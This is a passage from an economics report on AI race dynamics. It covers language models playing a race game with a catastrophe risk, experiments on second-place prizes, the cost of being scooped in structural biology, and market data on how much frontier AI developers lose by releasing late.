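| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, and the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, so it must have rarely done so at 60% either. Because it was playing itself, these choices gave both sides a higher expected total at every risk level than always making the opposite choice would have.

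An average can also hide how varied the play is. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of all 760 histories by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 history fell into one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the model closest to the human average, but it fit the patterns least, with 52% of its histories matching none of them.

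The populations also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each population's choices and measured how much it relied on each piece of information about the game. The rival's last choice had 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. The 48% for people is a share of very little predictive power, because the classifier was barely better than chance at predicting their choices (54% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%).

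These results depend heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues told models to play as the most risk-seeking of six characters instead of the most cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk appetite had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (r = −0.015).

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game either. The detailed comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, it would be risky to use language models as a cheap substitute for people when studying how developers respond to a new payoff.

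### Experiments that changed the second prize

Both AI race experiments keep the prize and the round payoffs constant, so they cannot measure the effect of a better second-place payoff. Raising the maximum risk makes an Unsafe victory less valuable compared with second place, but it also makes Unsafe play more dangerous for anyone who wins or ties, and the data can't separate the two effects.

Adding a second prize to this game could lead players to lose on purpose without playing much more safely. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the rival always chooses Unsafe, and players who tie share both prizes equally. By simple arithmetic, a second prize of about 13 units would be enough to make a player prefer finishing half a step behind to tying. The player would need only one Safe round to do this and could choose Unsafe in all the others, because losers never face the risk draw. An experiment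 on second prizes and safety would therefore need a risk that also affects the loser, as a shared catastrophe does.

Tournament experiments not framed around AI have varied the second prize. In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) ran contests between three people who could spend money on effort, which raised their expected score, and on spread, which left the expected score unchanged but made very high and very low scores more likely. Spread is the closer parallel to cutting safety, since it is a gamble that can bring first place or ruin. The prizes always totaled 360 Danish crowns (about $61), and only their division changed.

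| Scheme | First prize | Second prize | Third prize | Predicted effort | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 360 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Single loser | 180 | 180 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Large differences | 210 | 120 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Small differences | 150 | 120 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

The predictions follow from how effort and spread change the chance of finishing in each place. If one of three equal contestants works a little harder, its chance of coming first rises, its chance of coming last falls by the same amount, and its chance of coming second stays the same. The reward for effort therefore depends on the gap between the first and third prizes. Extra spread makes first and last place more likely and second place less likely. It is worthwhile only if the first and third prizes together exceed twice the second prize by enough to cover its cost. Of the four schemes, only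 winner-take-all meets this condition.

As predicted, contestants spent substantial amounts on spread under winner-take-all, but they did not put in significantly more effort than under the other schemes, although the theory predicts much more. The single-loser scheme, in which second place pays as much as first, combined fairly high effort with little gambling. Andersson and colleagues judge it the best of the four schemes and winner-take-all the worst. Contestants also liked winner-take-all least.

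The differences between schemes were smaller than the theory predicts, and behaviour was slow to change. This fits other experiments. Andersson and colleagues describe a contest by Nieken (2010) in which about half of the contestants still weren't choosing the high-variance option after 27 rounds, although in theory all of them should have. Some contestants take too much risk instead. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2016) found that people in a betting contest took risks that could not benefit them, and took more of them when there were more competitors. If developers behave similarly, a higher ρ would make them more careful, but by less than a model such as Gan's implies.

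Andersson and colleagues' comparison mixes two changes that would both raise ρ, because with the total prize fixed, a larger second prize means a smaller first prize. Their result also depends on there being a third place. With two equal contestants and prizes for first and second place only, extra spread doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and a larger second prize affects the race only by reducing effort. The single-loser result is therefore more relevant to a field of several AI companies, where a failed gamble could drop a company from second place to fourth, than to a race between two states.

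## What second place has paid in science, medicines and older product markets

In an experiment, the designer sets the prizes, but measuring the rewards for second place in the field requires records of many races over similar tasks, covering the losers as well as the winners. Such records are scarce because people who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no evidence of it.

Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the field's central archive, the Protein Data Bank, to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams independently worked out the structure of the same protein or a closely related one.

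### What scooped teams lose

Journals require scientists to deposit a structure in the archive before publishing it. The archive records the deposit date but keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure.

Hill and Stein count a race when one team's structure becomes public after a second team has deposited its own structure but before the second team's is released. The second team therefore finished without seeing its rival's result, and would probably have been first without that rival. Its structure still appears in the archive even if it gives up on publishing. Hill and Stein exclude near-ties, in which the releases came less than two weeks apart.

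In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden did, and it was released two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

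The table gives the averages for all races.

| Outcome | Winning teams | Effect of coming second |
|---|---|---|
| Paper published | 88% | 2.6 points lower |
| Paper in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6.2 points lower |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 21% lower |
| Among the 10% most cited papers | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

The first paper receives 56% of the pair's citations and the second 44%, so the payoff ratio ρ is about 0.79. Chance did not entirely decide who won, since 28% of winning teams and 22% of losing teams came from top-50 universities. But the teams' track records predict only a small difference in citations, and controlling for differences between the teams lowers the estimated citation penalty for losing only from 24.5% to 20.8%.

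Members of scooped teams also received 20% fewer citations for their other papers over the next five years. The drop was 34% for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for more experienced ones. Scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to publish another structure, although those who continued published about as many papers as the winners.

### Lags, editors and reputations

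The citation penalty for publishing second grows with the lag. Second papers released within about a month of the first received as many citations as the first, while those released eight months later received about half as many. A compounding loss of 8% per month would also halve citations after eight months. The lag may not cause the whole difference, though, because teams partly choose how fast to publish and weaker projects may take longer.

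Journal editors' decisions account for much of the penalty. When both papers reached ranked journals, the second received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* published some scooped papers, but 90% of these were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Journals can therefore reduce the penalty by changing their rules. *PLoS Biology*, for example, has a policy of considering scooped papers.

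A team's reputation also affects its share of citations. Hill and Stein call a team high-reputation if its record and affiliation predict an above-median number of citations. Such a team received 65% of the combined citations when it beat a low-reputation team, and still received 54% when it lost to one.

| Team and rival | Share of citations if first | Share if second | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
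| High-reputation team against a low-reputation rival | 65% | 54% | 0.83 |
| Low-reputation team against a high-reputation rival | 46% | 35% | 0.76 |

The last column is simple arithmetic and assumes that both kinds of race receive the same total number of citations. It compares each team's share when it loses with its share when it wins. Dividing the loser's share by the winner's in races won by low-reputation teams would give 1.17, which would suggest that second place earned more citations than first. Those losers did well because of their reputations, and they would have done better by winning. It is easy to make the same mistake with companies when a famous firm enters a market late and outsells an unknown pioneer.

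Hill and Stein found 1,778 projects in which a team had collected its data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's structure came out. These teams spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams scooped after depositing. They tended to cover more proteins and to write more about what the proteins do. They were also more likely to use a method that builds a new structure from a similar known one, so the winner's work helped them finish. Even so, their citation gap was 28%, compared with 21% in the main sample.

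### What scientists believe they would lose

Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, asking them to imagine they had just completed a very promising project. They invited 8,984 scientists and received 822 replies. The last column below covers the most comparable races, in which the losing team was scooped soon after depositing and one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

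| | Scientists' average estimate | All data | Comparable races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citation penalty if scooped | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists believed that ρ was about 0.41, but the data suggest 0.79 or a little more. The expected loss, which is the chance of being scooped times the penalty, is 16% of a project's citations by their estimates and about 1% in the comparable races. Part of the gap may arise because scientists also feel scooped by related papers that the archive would not match to the same protein. The 9% who replied may also have been unusually worried. But scientists decide how fast to work based on the penalty they expect, so an exaggerated fear of losing can make them rush as much as a real winner-take-all prize would.

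### Whether the most contested proteins are done worse

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how this competition affects quality. A scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time makes the work better but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The scientist's expected credit is the quality of the work multiplied by the weighted average of first and second prizes from the basic payoff expression. Unlike a catastrophe in an AI race, which ruins everyone's payoff, poor work in this model lowers only the payoff of the team that did it.

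The model does not assume that the winner takes all. Suppose a rival is certainly in the race, and may have started at any time from Δ months earlier to Δ months later. Leaving out discounting, their assumptions imply that

monthly cost of delay = (1 − ρ) / [Δ(1 + ρ)].

This is the formula for two evenly matched labs in Gan's model, with contest sensitivity κ equal to 2/Δ. If Δ is 12 months, a lab loses about 1% of its expected payoff for each month of delay at the measured ρ of 0.79, and 3.5% at the 0.41 that scientists expect. With no second prize, the loss would be 8.3%.

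The model also predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, because they attract the most rivals. Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive. They used characteristics known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They call this prediction the project's potential. Their quality index combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the data and the proposed structure, and the number of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

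In ordinary university and company laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 10% likely to be in a race, compared with 6% for proteins at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the high-potential proteins two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took about 1.8 years from data collection to deposit, but the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

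Controlling for the size of the molecule reduces the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. The gap is still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed is then no longer statistically significant.

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, and had much less reason to care about being first. For low-potential proteins, the quality of their structures was about the same as other teams'. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but it fell 0.4 standard deviations further among the other teams. Hill and Stein regard this difference as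 a conservative estimate of the effect of competition. The other teams also worked faster on high-potential proteins, while the structural-genomics groups slowed down slightly.

The direct link between racing and quality is less clear. Proteins that were in a race differed in quality from others of similar size by only 0.018 standard deviations, which is not significant. Hill and Stein argue that the races they can identify are a noisy measure of the competition scientists fear. They therefore compare human proteins with those from other organisms, because human proteins attract more medical interest. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and they estimate that this extra competition lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations.

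Taken literally, that would mean that going from no chance of a race to certainty of one lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. One explanation is that fear of rivals rises much more than the number of observed races, which would fit the survey. Another is that human proteins differ in ways the size controls miss. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive projects. This makes it more likely that competition causes some of the loss, although the experiment measures only what people say they would do.

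Neither study changed the second prize itself, but the simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* does. Rewarding simulated scientists for being first gradually leads them to run smaller and less reliable studies. Higher payoffs for second results weaken this effect, as does a higher cost of starting a study. The result supports policies like that of *PLoS Biology*, but it does not show how much more careful real scientists become when a journal adopts one.

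### What poor structures cost medicine

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug for it requires more detail. About 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a proposed drug-design standard for sharpness, and about 45% fell short of the one for fit. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best structure falls below these standards.

Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures whose quality had suffered from racing. The first teams could have avoided this waste by taking more time. But the field could at least repair the damage, which may not be possible after an accident with a powerful AI system.

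### Pioneers that disappear from the data

In ordinary product markets, researchers usually measure second place by market share. Urban, Carter, Gaskin and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, estimated how a brand's share depends on its order of entry. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, also counted failed pioneers and found much smaller advantages from going first.

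Leaving out failed pioneers creates survivor bias, the error of studying only the firms that lasted. Suppose three firms enter each of ten markets. In six markets, all three survive, and the first, second and third entrants hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. In the other four, the pioneer goes bankrupt, leaving the second entrant with 60% and the third with 40%.

A researcher who surveys these markets years later may mistake the oldest surviving firm for the pioneer. The table shows how much this error changes the result.

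| | Pioneer's average share | Second entrant's average share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 54% | 34% | 0.63 |
| All entrants | 30% | 42% | 1.4 |

In this example, the survey makes pioneering look valuable even though the second entrant did better on average. Data can also mislead in the opposite direction, making second place look better than it was if failed followers are missing. Hill and Stein's figures show a mild version of this. The citation penalty is 21% when unpublished papers count as zero, but 16% among races in which both papers reached ranked journals.

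Even a complete record of market shares would not give ρ directly. A follower that copied cheaply may make more profit than the pioneer despite having a smaller share, and a pioneer that eventually failed may have earned a lot before it did.

### How long a lead lasts

A follower's earnings also depend on how many years of sales are left when it launches. Suppose a new type of medicine earns 100 a year for ten years, until cheap copies arrive. If a second company launches after one year and takes 40% of sales from then on, it earns 360 and the first company earns 640. If the second company's drug is better and takes 60%, it earns 540 and the first company earns 460. But if the better drug arrives after five years, it earns only 300, against 700 for the first company. A better product can therefore make up for a short delay, but a long one leaves too little time to catch up.

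AI developers replace their models much more often than drug companies replace medicines. A six-month delay uses up 5% of a ten-year product life, but half of a one-year life. Coming second in AI could therefore forfeit much of the payoff from a single model. But the next model gives the follower another chance to lead, whereas only one team can be first to publish a given protein.

How much a late release harms a developer overall thus depends on whether the loss carries over to later models. In science some of it does, as the 20% fall in citations to other work shows. Hill and Stein's estimates of the effect after ten years are smaller and imprecise. They also cite Thompson and Kuhn (2020), who found that winners of patent races went on to innovate more than losers. For an AI company, the comparable loss would be revenue, data or staff that it needed for its next model.

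A scooped team can still publish its protein structure, because American law does not allow patents on naturally occurring proteins. Similarly, an AI developer can usually sell a model that does much the same as its rival's. Where a patent shuts the follower out completely, as in Loury's model, the follower earns nothing, and a ρ of 0.79 would be far too high.

The figure of 0.79 still can't be applied to AI revenue. A second paper on the same protein mostly confirms the first, while a second AI model may be cheaper or better at some tasks, which would raise ρ. But ρ would be lowered by customers having to pay for each model they use, since scientists can cite both papers for free.

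The survey may be more relevant to AI than the citation counts are. Structural biologists had a public archive of more than a thousand races, yet they expected a penalty nearly three times as large as the one in the data. AI developers have far fewer past races to learn from, so they could easily misjudge what second place is worth too.

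## Market data on first-mover advantage in frontier AI

The market for frontier AI models, the most capable ones on sale at any time, is only about four years old, and competitors are still overtaking each other. But researchers and payment companies have tracked who uses and pays for these models, which gives some idea of what a company loses by arriving late.

A company can be first in this market in two ways. It can be the first to win a mass audience for an AI assistant, as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, gaining name recognition and habitual users. It can also be the first to release a model at a new level of capability, and for a while no rival can sell anything as good. One company doesn't always do both. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contested Ground* that Google looked like the clear technological leader in the 2010s. It owned the research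 company DeepMind and helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI built the consumer market.

A company that delays a model for safety usually has customers already. It risks reaching a capability level after its competitors, so evidence about capability leads is more relevant here than ChatGPT's early start.

### How long a capability lead lasts

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the best score over time on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead. The lead has changed more often since then, usually with the new leader only slightly ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that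 the capability lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. It also estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months.

Short stays at the top mean the leading developers are close together. They don't show what a lead is worth while it lasts, so they are not evidence of a low contest sensitivity, κ.

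A developer that reaches an old capability level late faces much lower prices. Demirer and colleagues find that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, an average drop of 25% a month. At that rate, a developer arriving four months late would find that the lowest price had fallen 68%. Its profit may not fall as far, since the cost of running such a model also drops.

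Prices for models near the frontier have been steady. Developers of closed models usually keep a model at its launch price for as long as they sell it, and charge about the same for its successor. A developer that releases a model a few months late can therefore still charge a frontier price if the model is close to the best.

Cheaper open models haven't taken the whole market either. They cost about 87% less than closed models with the same test score. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, open models' share of usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that this share stayed below 30%, which contradicts the August figure.) Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers still use closed models because the test scores may miss real differences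 in quality, or because customers worry about privacy and support.

When the lead changes hands quickly, a delayed model can easily miss its chance to lead. Suppose a developer releases a model every 26 weeks and each one leads for seven weeks. The developer earns 100 a week while it leads and 60 a week otherwise, or 1,840 per half-year. If it delays one model by seven weeks and a rival passes that model before its release, the model never leads and the developer earns 1,560, or 15% less. If the next model comes out on its original date, the loss ends there. If every later model is also seven weeks late, the developer may lose 15% every half-year after that.

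### Sales through programming interfaces

Businesses that build AI into their own software usually buy access through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that companies' annual spending on this access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear.

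In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter usage from January to April 2025. Use of an improved model jumped at release and settled within a few weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this pattern even though Google had not previously been known for leading models. A developer that releases a good model late can therefore still find customers quickly, but its rivals can also gain customers quickly while it waits.

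Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to December 2025. The ten most popular models that month had about 60% of all usage, up from about 30% in September. Their introduction gives 20% for four months earlier. None of the ten existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 were among the most popular models in the first half of the year but had negligible shares by the end. The leading company changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just above 40% by the middle, and xAI gained ground on both from late August.

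Demirer and colleagues compared the use of other popular models before and after each launch to find out where the new model's customers came from.

| Launch | Other models afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024, on Microsoft's Azure) | Share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell steeply |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, February 2025) | No visible loss; total usage grew |
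| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; little change for rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, spring 2025) | Growth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off, with no sharp break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Leading rivals continued on their earlier trends |

On OpenRouter, new models mostly replaced older models from the same developer or attracted new usage. A developer that launches a few weeks after its rival may therefore keep most of its existing customers and mainly miss out on new ones.

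This evidence has limits. The charts cover only about 20 days on either side of each OpenRouter launch, and a large customer may need longer than that to test a new model. Usage was growing so fast that a model could lose potential customers to a rival and still grow. Total usage didn't rise much above its trend after most launches, so it is hard to be sure that the launches enlarged the market. xAI's share of usage also overstates its income, because the coding app Roo Code offered Grok Code Fast 1 free of charge.

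In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more usage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding test (60% versus 73%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test didn't measure, a better brand, or a closer fit with popular coding tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for only a few weeks, at first with limits on its use, so some customers may not have switched yet.

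The market is also more concentrated within each kind of task than overall. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Most of the task categories scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. With two firms, a score of 8,000 would mean shares of about 89% and 11%, so second place would get about an eighth as much as first. Several companies do well overall partly because they lead in different tasks. Coding customers moved to new models quickly, while people using models for trivia or marketing were slower to change. A company that releases late would therefore probably lose more in coding.

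It is less clear how many API customers use several companies' models at once. Fradkin finds that coding apps such as Cline and Roo Code send requests to models from Anthropic, Google and others, but each app has many users, who may each stick to one model. Demirer and colleagues have records for individual firms on Azure, where the share using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their usage to one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimenting with the others. However, almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, and these figures count a firm as using several models even if it used two from OpenAI and paid no other developer.

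OpenRouter is not representative of the whole market either. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, programming makes up nearly half of its usage, and some large coding tools don't buy through it.

### Business customers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay each AI company. Most of these customers are in the United States. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* gives the figures for April 2026, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives those for October. The 2025 values below are approximate and follow from the growth The Decoder reports.

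| Date | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 9% | about 32% | 0.27 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 1.07 |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 1.10 |

In a year, the later entrant went from having about a quarter as many customers as the pioneer to having slightly more. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, later reported a shift back towards OpenAI in August. In October, the share of firms paying SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, so newer competitors could still enter the market.

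Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's gain did not come at OpenAI's expense. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI product. The share paying Anthropic and the share paying OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least half of the firms that paid for AI, and about 70% of those that paid OpenAI. These figures are better evidence of multi-homing than the Azure figures because they count payments to different developers, but they don't measure how evenly each firm divides its spending.

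Menlo Ventures found an earlier change of leader. In its mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in enterprise market share, and most organisations used several models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits from this result. But Menlo and Ramp could both be right, because Ramp counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. Anthropic may have won the large spenders before it won the most customers.

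Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16 for the median firm overall. Losing a handful of these heavy users would barely change an AI company's place in Ramp's index but could cost it much of its revenue.

In October, 69.5% of AI spending went to OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. On OpenRouter, by contrast, most usage goes to models well below the frontier, partly because cheap models can process many tokens for little money. A developer that fell behind the frontier might keep much of its usage but lose access to most of the revenue.

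### Consumers

ChatGPT's early start seems to have lasted better among consumers. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses worldwide app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The authors work at universities, but the article appears on the website of Charles River Associates, a consultancy whose economists have advised Microsoft and other technology firms on competition cases involving AI. Evidence that no single company will dominate the market is useful to such clients.

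| Mobile app, December 2025 | Daily users | Share of users | Revenue per user per day | Total revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 392 million | 78.5% | $0.024 | $9.4 million |
| Gemini | just over 60 million | 12.5% | $0.0018 | about $0.1 million |
| Claude | 2.5 million | 0.5% | $0.076 | $0.19 million |

The last column is simple arithmetic. Claude earns more than Gemini despite having far fewer users, but neither makes much more than 2% of what ChatGPT does. Gemini also helps keep people using Google's search engine, where Google sells advertising, and these figures don't include that benefit.

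Cohen and colleagues examined 15 launches and found that total daily users rose after every one, by an average of 13.7% over 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for example, ChatGPT's audience grew as well. The researchers conclude that the companies are not in a zero-sum contest, but acknowledge that they can't show that the launches caused the growth. Some of the 30-day periods overlap, so the same new users may count towards more than one launch. In a market growing this quickly, total daily users would also have risen after most dates without a launch.

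A company can also lose market share while gaining users. During the study period, ChatGPT's daily users more than tripled from 122 million to 392 million, while its share fell from 89% to about 79%. If it had kept its original share of the larger market, it would have had about 50 million more daily users.

A survey of engaged users helps explain how ChatGPT can keep its lead while people try its competitors. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited 388 people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. Average satisfaction was almost the same for Claude (3.80 out of 5), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78).

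People's first assistant may affect what they think of the others. ChatGPT users who started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who started with another assistant gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which a first experience sets the standard for later ones. Selection could produce the same gap, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left, and those who started with another assistant may have been looking for alternatives from the beginning. The comparison was exploratory and rests on groups of 100 and 39 people.

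Trying several assistants also costs nothing when they have free versions. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT and opens Gemini once in six months counts as a user of both platforms but pays only OpenAI. When Awan and colleagues asked paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, 44% said they would keep their plan, 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI tools. The respondents were AI enthusiasts on Reddit, who probably try more products than the average person, so loyalty to ChatGPT may be stronger in the general population.

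Asoni and colleagues give structural reasons to doubt that an early lead will last as long in AI as it did in search and social media. One person's use of an assistant does not make it much more valuable to others, whereas a social network has little value without other members. AI companies also find it harder than search engines do to turn user activity directly into a better product. And because good models are expensive to run, a leader can't easily offer everything for free, which would prevent newcomers from competing on price. Asoni and colleagues warn that personalisation could change this. They also disclose that some of them have advised Microsoft and that one has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

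### Revenue and valuations

Market shares are a poor guide to the payoff if competitors earn different amounts from each customer. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. The investment firm compiled these unaudited figures from press reports and company statements.

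Anthropic has since published fuller accounts in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds that $11.6 billion of this came in the second quarter, more than twice the company's total revenue from 2023 to 2025. Half-year and quarterly accounts in such filings are normally unaudited too.

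Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to at most about 65% in the third. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year provided $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. That implies total revenue of about $35 billion, and subtracting the earlier quarters leaves between $15 billion and $19 billion for the third.

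Existing customers accounted for a large part of this growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Either few of them left, or those who stayed increased their spending even more. But Anthropic was releasing models at or near the frontier during this period, so the figure doesn't show how loyal those customers would have been during a long delay.

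OpenAI had published no comparable accounts. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June. The app-store estimate of $9.4 million a day equals about $3.4 billion a year, but it excludes desktop subscriptions, API sales and business contracts. Even full accounts from both companies would have to be compared carefully, because Anthropic reports revenue gross, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes. Its figures include the share its sales partners keep, so they look larger than those of competitors that report net.

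A race model's payoffs should count profit rather than revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters shown in the prospectus. Sacra puts its operating loss for the first nine months at $1.3 billion. (The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half came mostly from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes.) A company in second place might have large sales and still make little money if it has to keep paying for frontier models.

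Valuations include the profits investors expect later. OpenAI raised money at a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, and Anthropic at $183 billion six months later. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to OpenAI's would have gone from below 1 to above 1 in little over a year. It would also be very unstable. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week of October 2026.

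### What the figures imply for ρ and κ

Dividing a later entrant's results by OpenAI's gives very different answers depending on the measure.

| Measure | Later entrant | Ratio to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily mobile revenue, December 2025 | Anthropic | 0.02 |
| Daily mobile users, December 2025 | Google | 0.16 |
| Ramp customers paying, October 2026 | Anthropic | 1.10 |

These numbers don't measure the payoff ratio, ρ, because they compare two different companies, as in Hill and Stein's races between teams of unequal reputation. Anthropic's results reflect both the disadvantage of entering the market later and the advantage of having models that programmers preferred.

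The success of later entrants therefore doesn't show that arriving late does little harm. Anthropic was late as a company, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most capable models in the world when it came out. Its sales may be better evidence of the rewards for being first with a capability than of the rewards for being second. A company that arrived late with a model no better than its rivals' would be a better test. Meta came closer to that description by 2025, and its Llama models had between 1% and 10% of OpenRouter's usage. Companies that did even worse may be missing from these studies, as failed pioneers were from older market surveys.

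A developer's own sales records could provide a cleaner estimate. Because the lead changes every few weeks, some models must have come out just before a similar rival and others just after. The difference in sales between the two groups, adjusted for quality, would be close to what ρ is meant to measure.

The market evidence is a little more informative about κ, and can help choose between the combinations of ρ and κ that fit Gan's racing speed. GPT-4 held the top test score for about a year. Under Gan's formula, a company that is a year behind in a two-company race still wins 29% of the time if κ is 0.075 and 14% of the time if it is 0.15, but only about 0.3% of the time if it is 0.49, the value needed when ρ is 0.8. Anthropic's overtaking OpenAI among Ramp's customers would be extremely unlikely if κ were 0.49, but unremarkable under the lower values.

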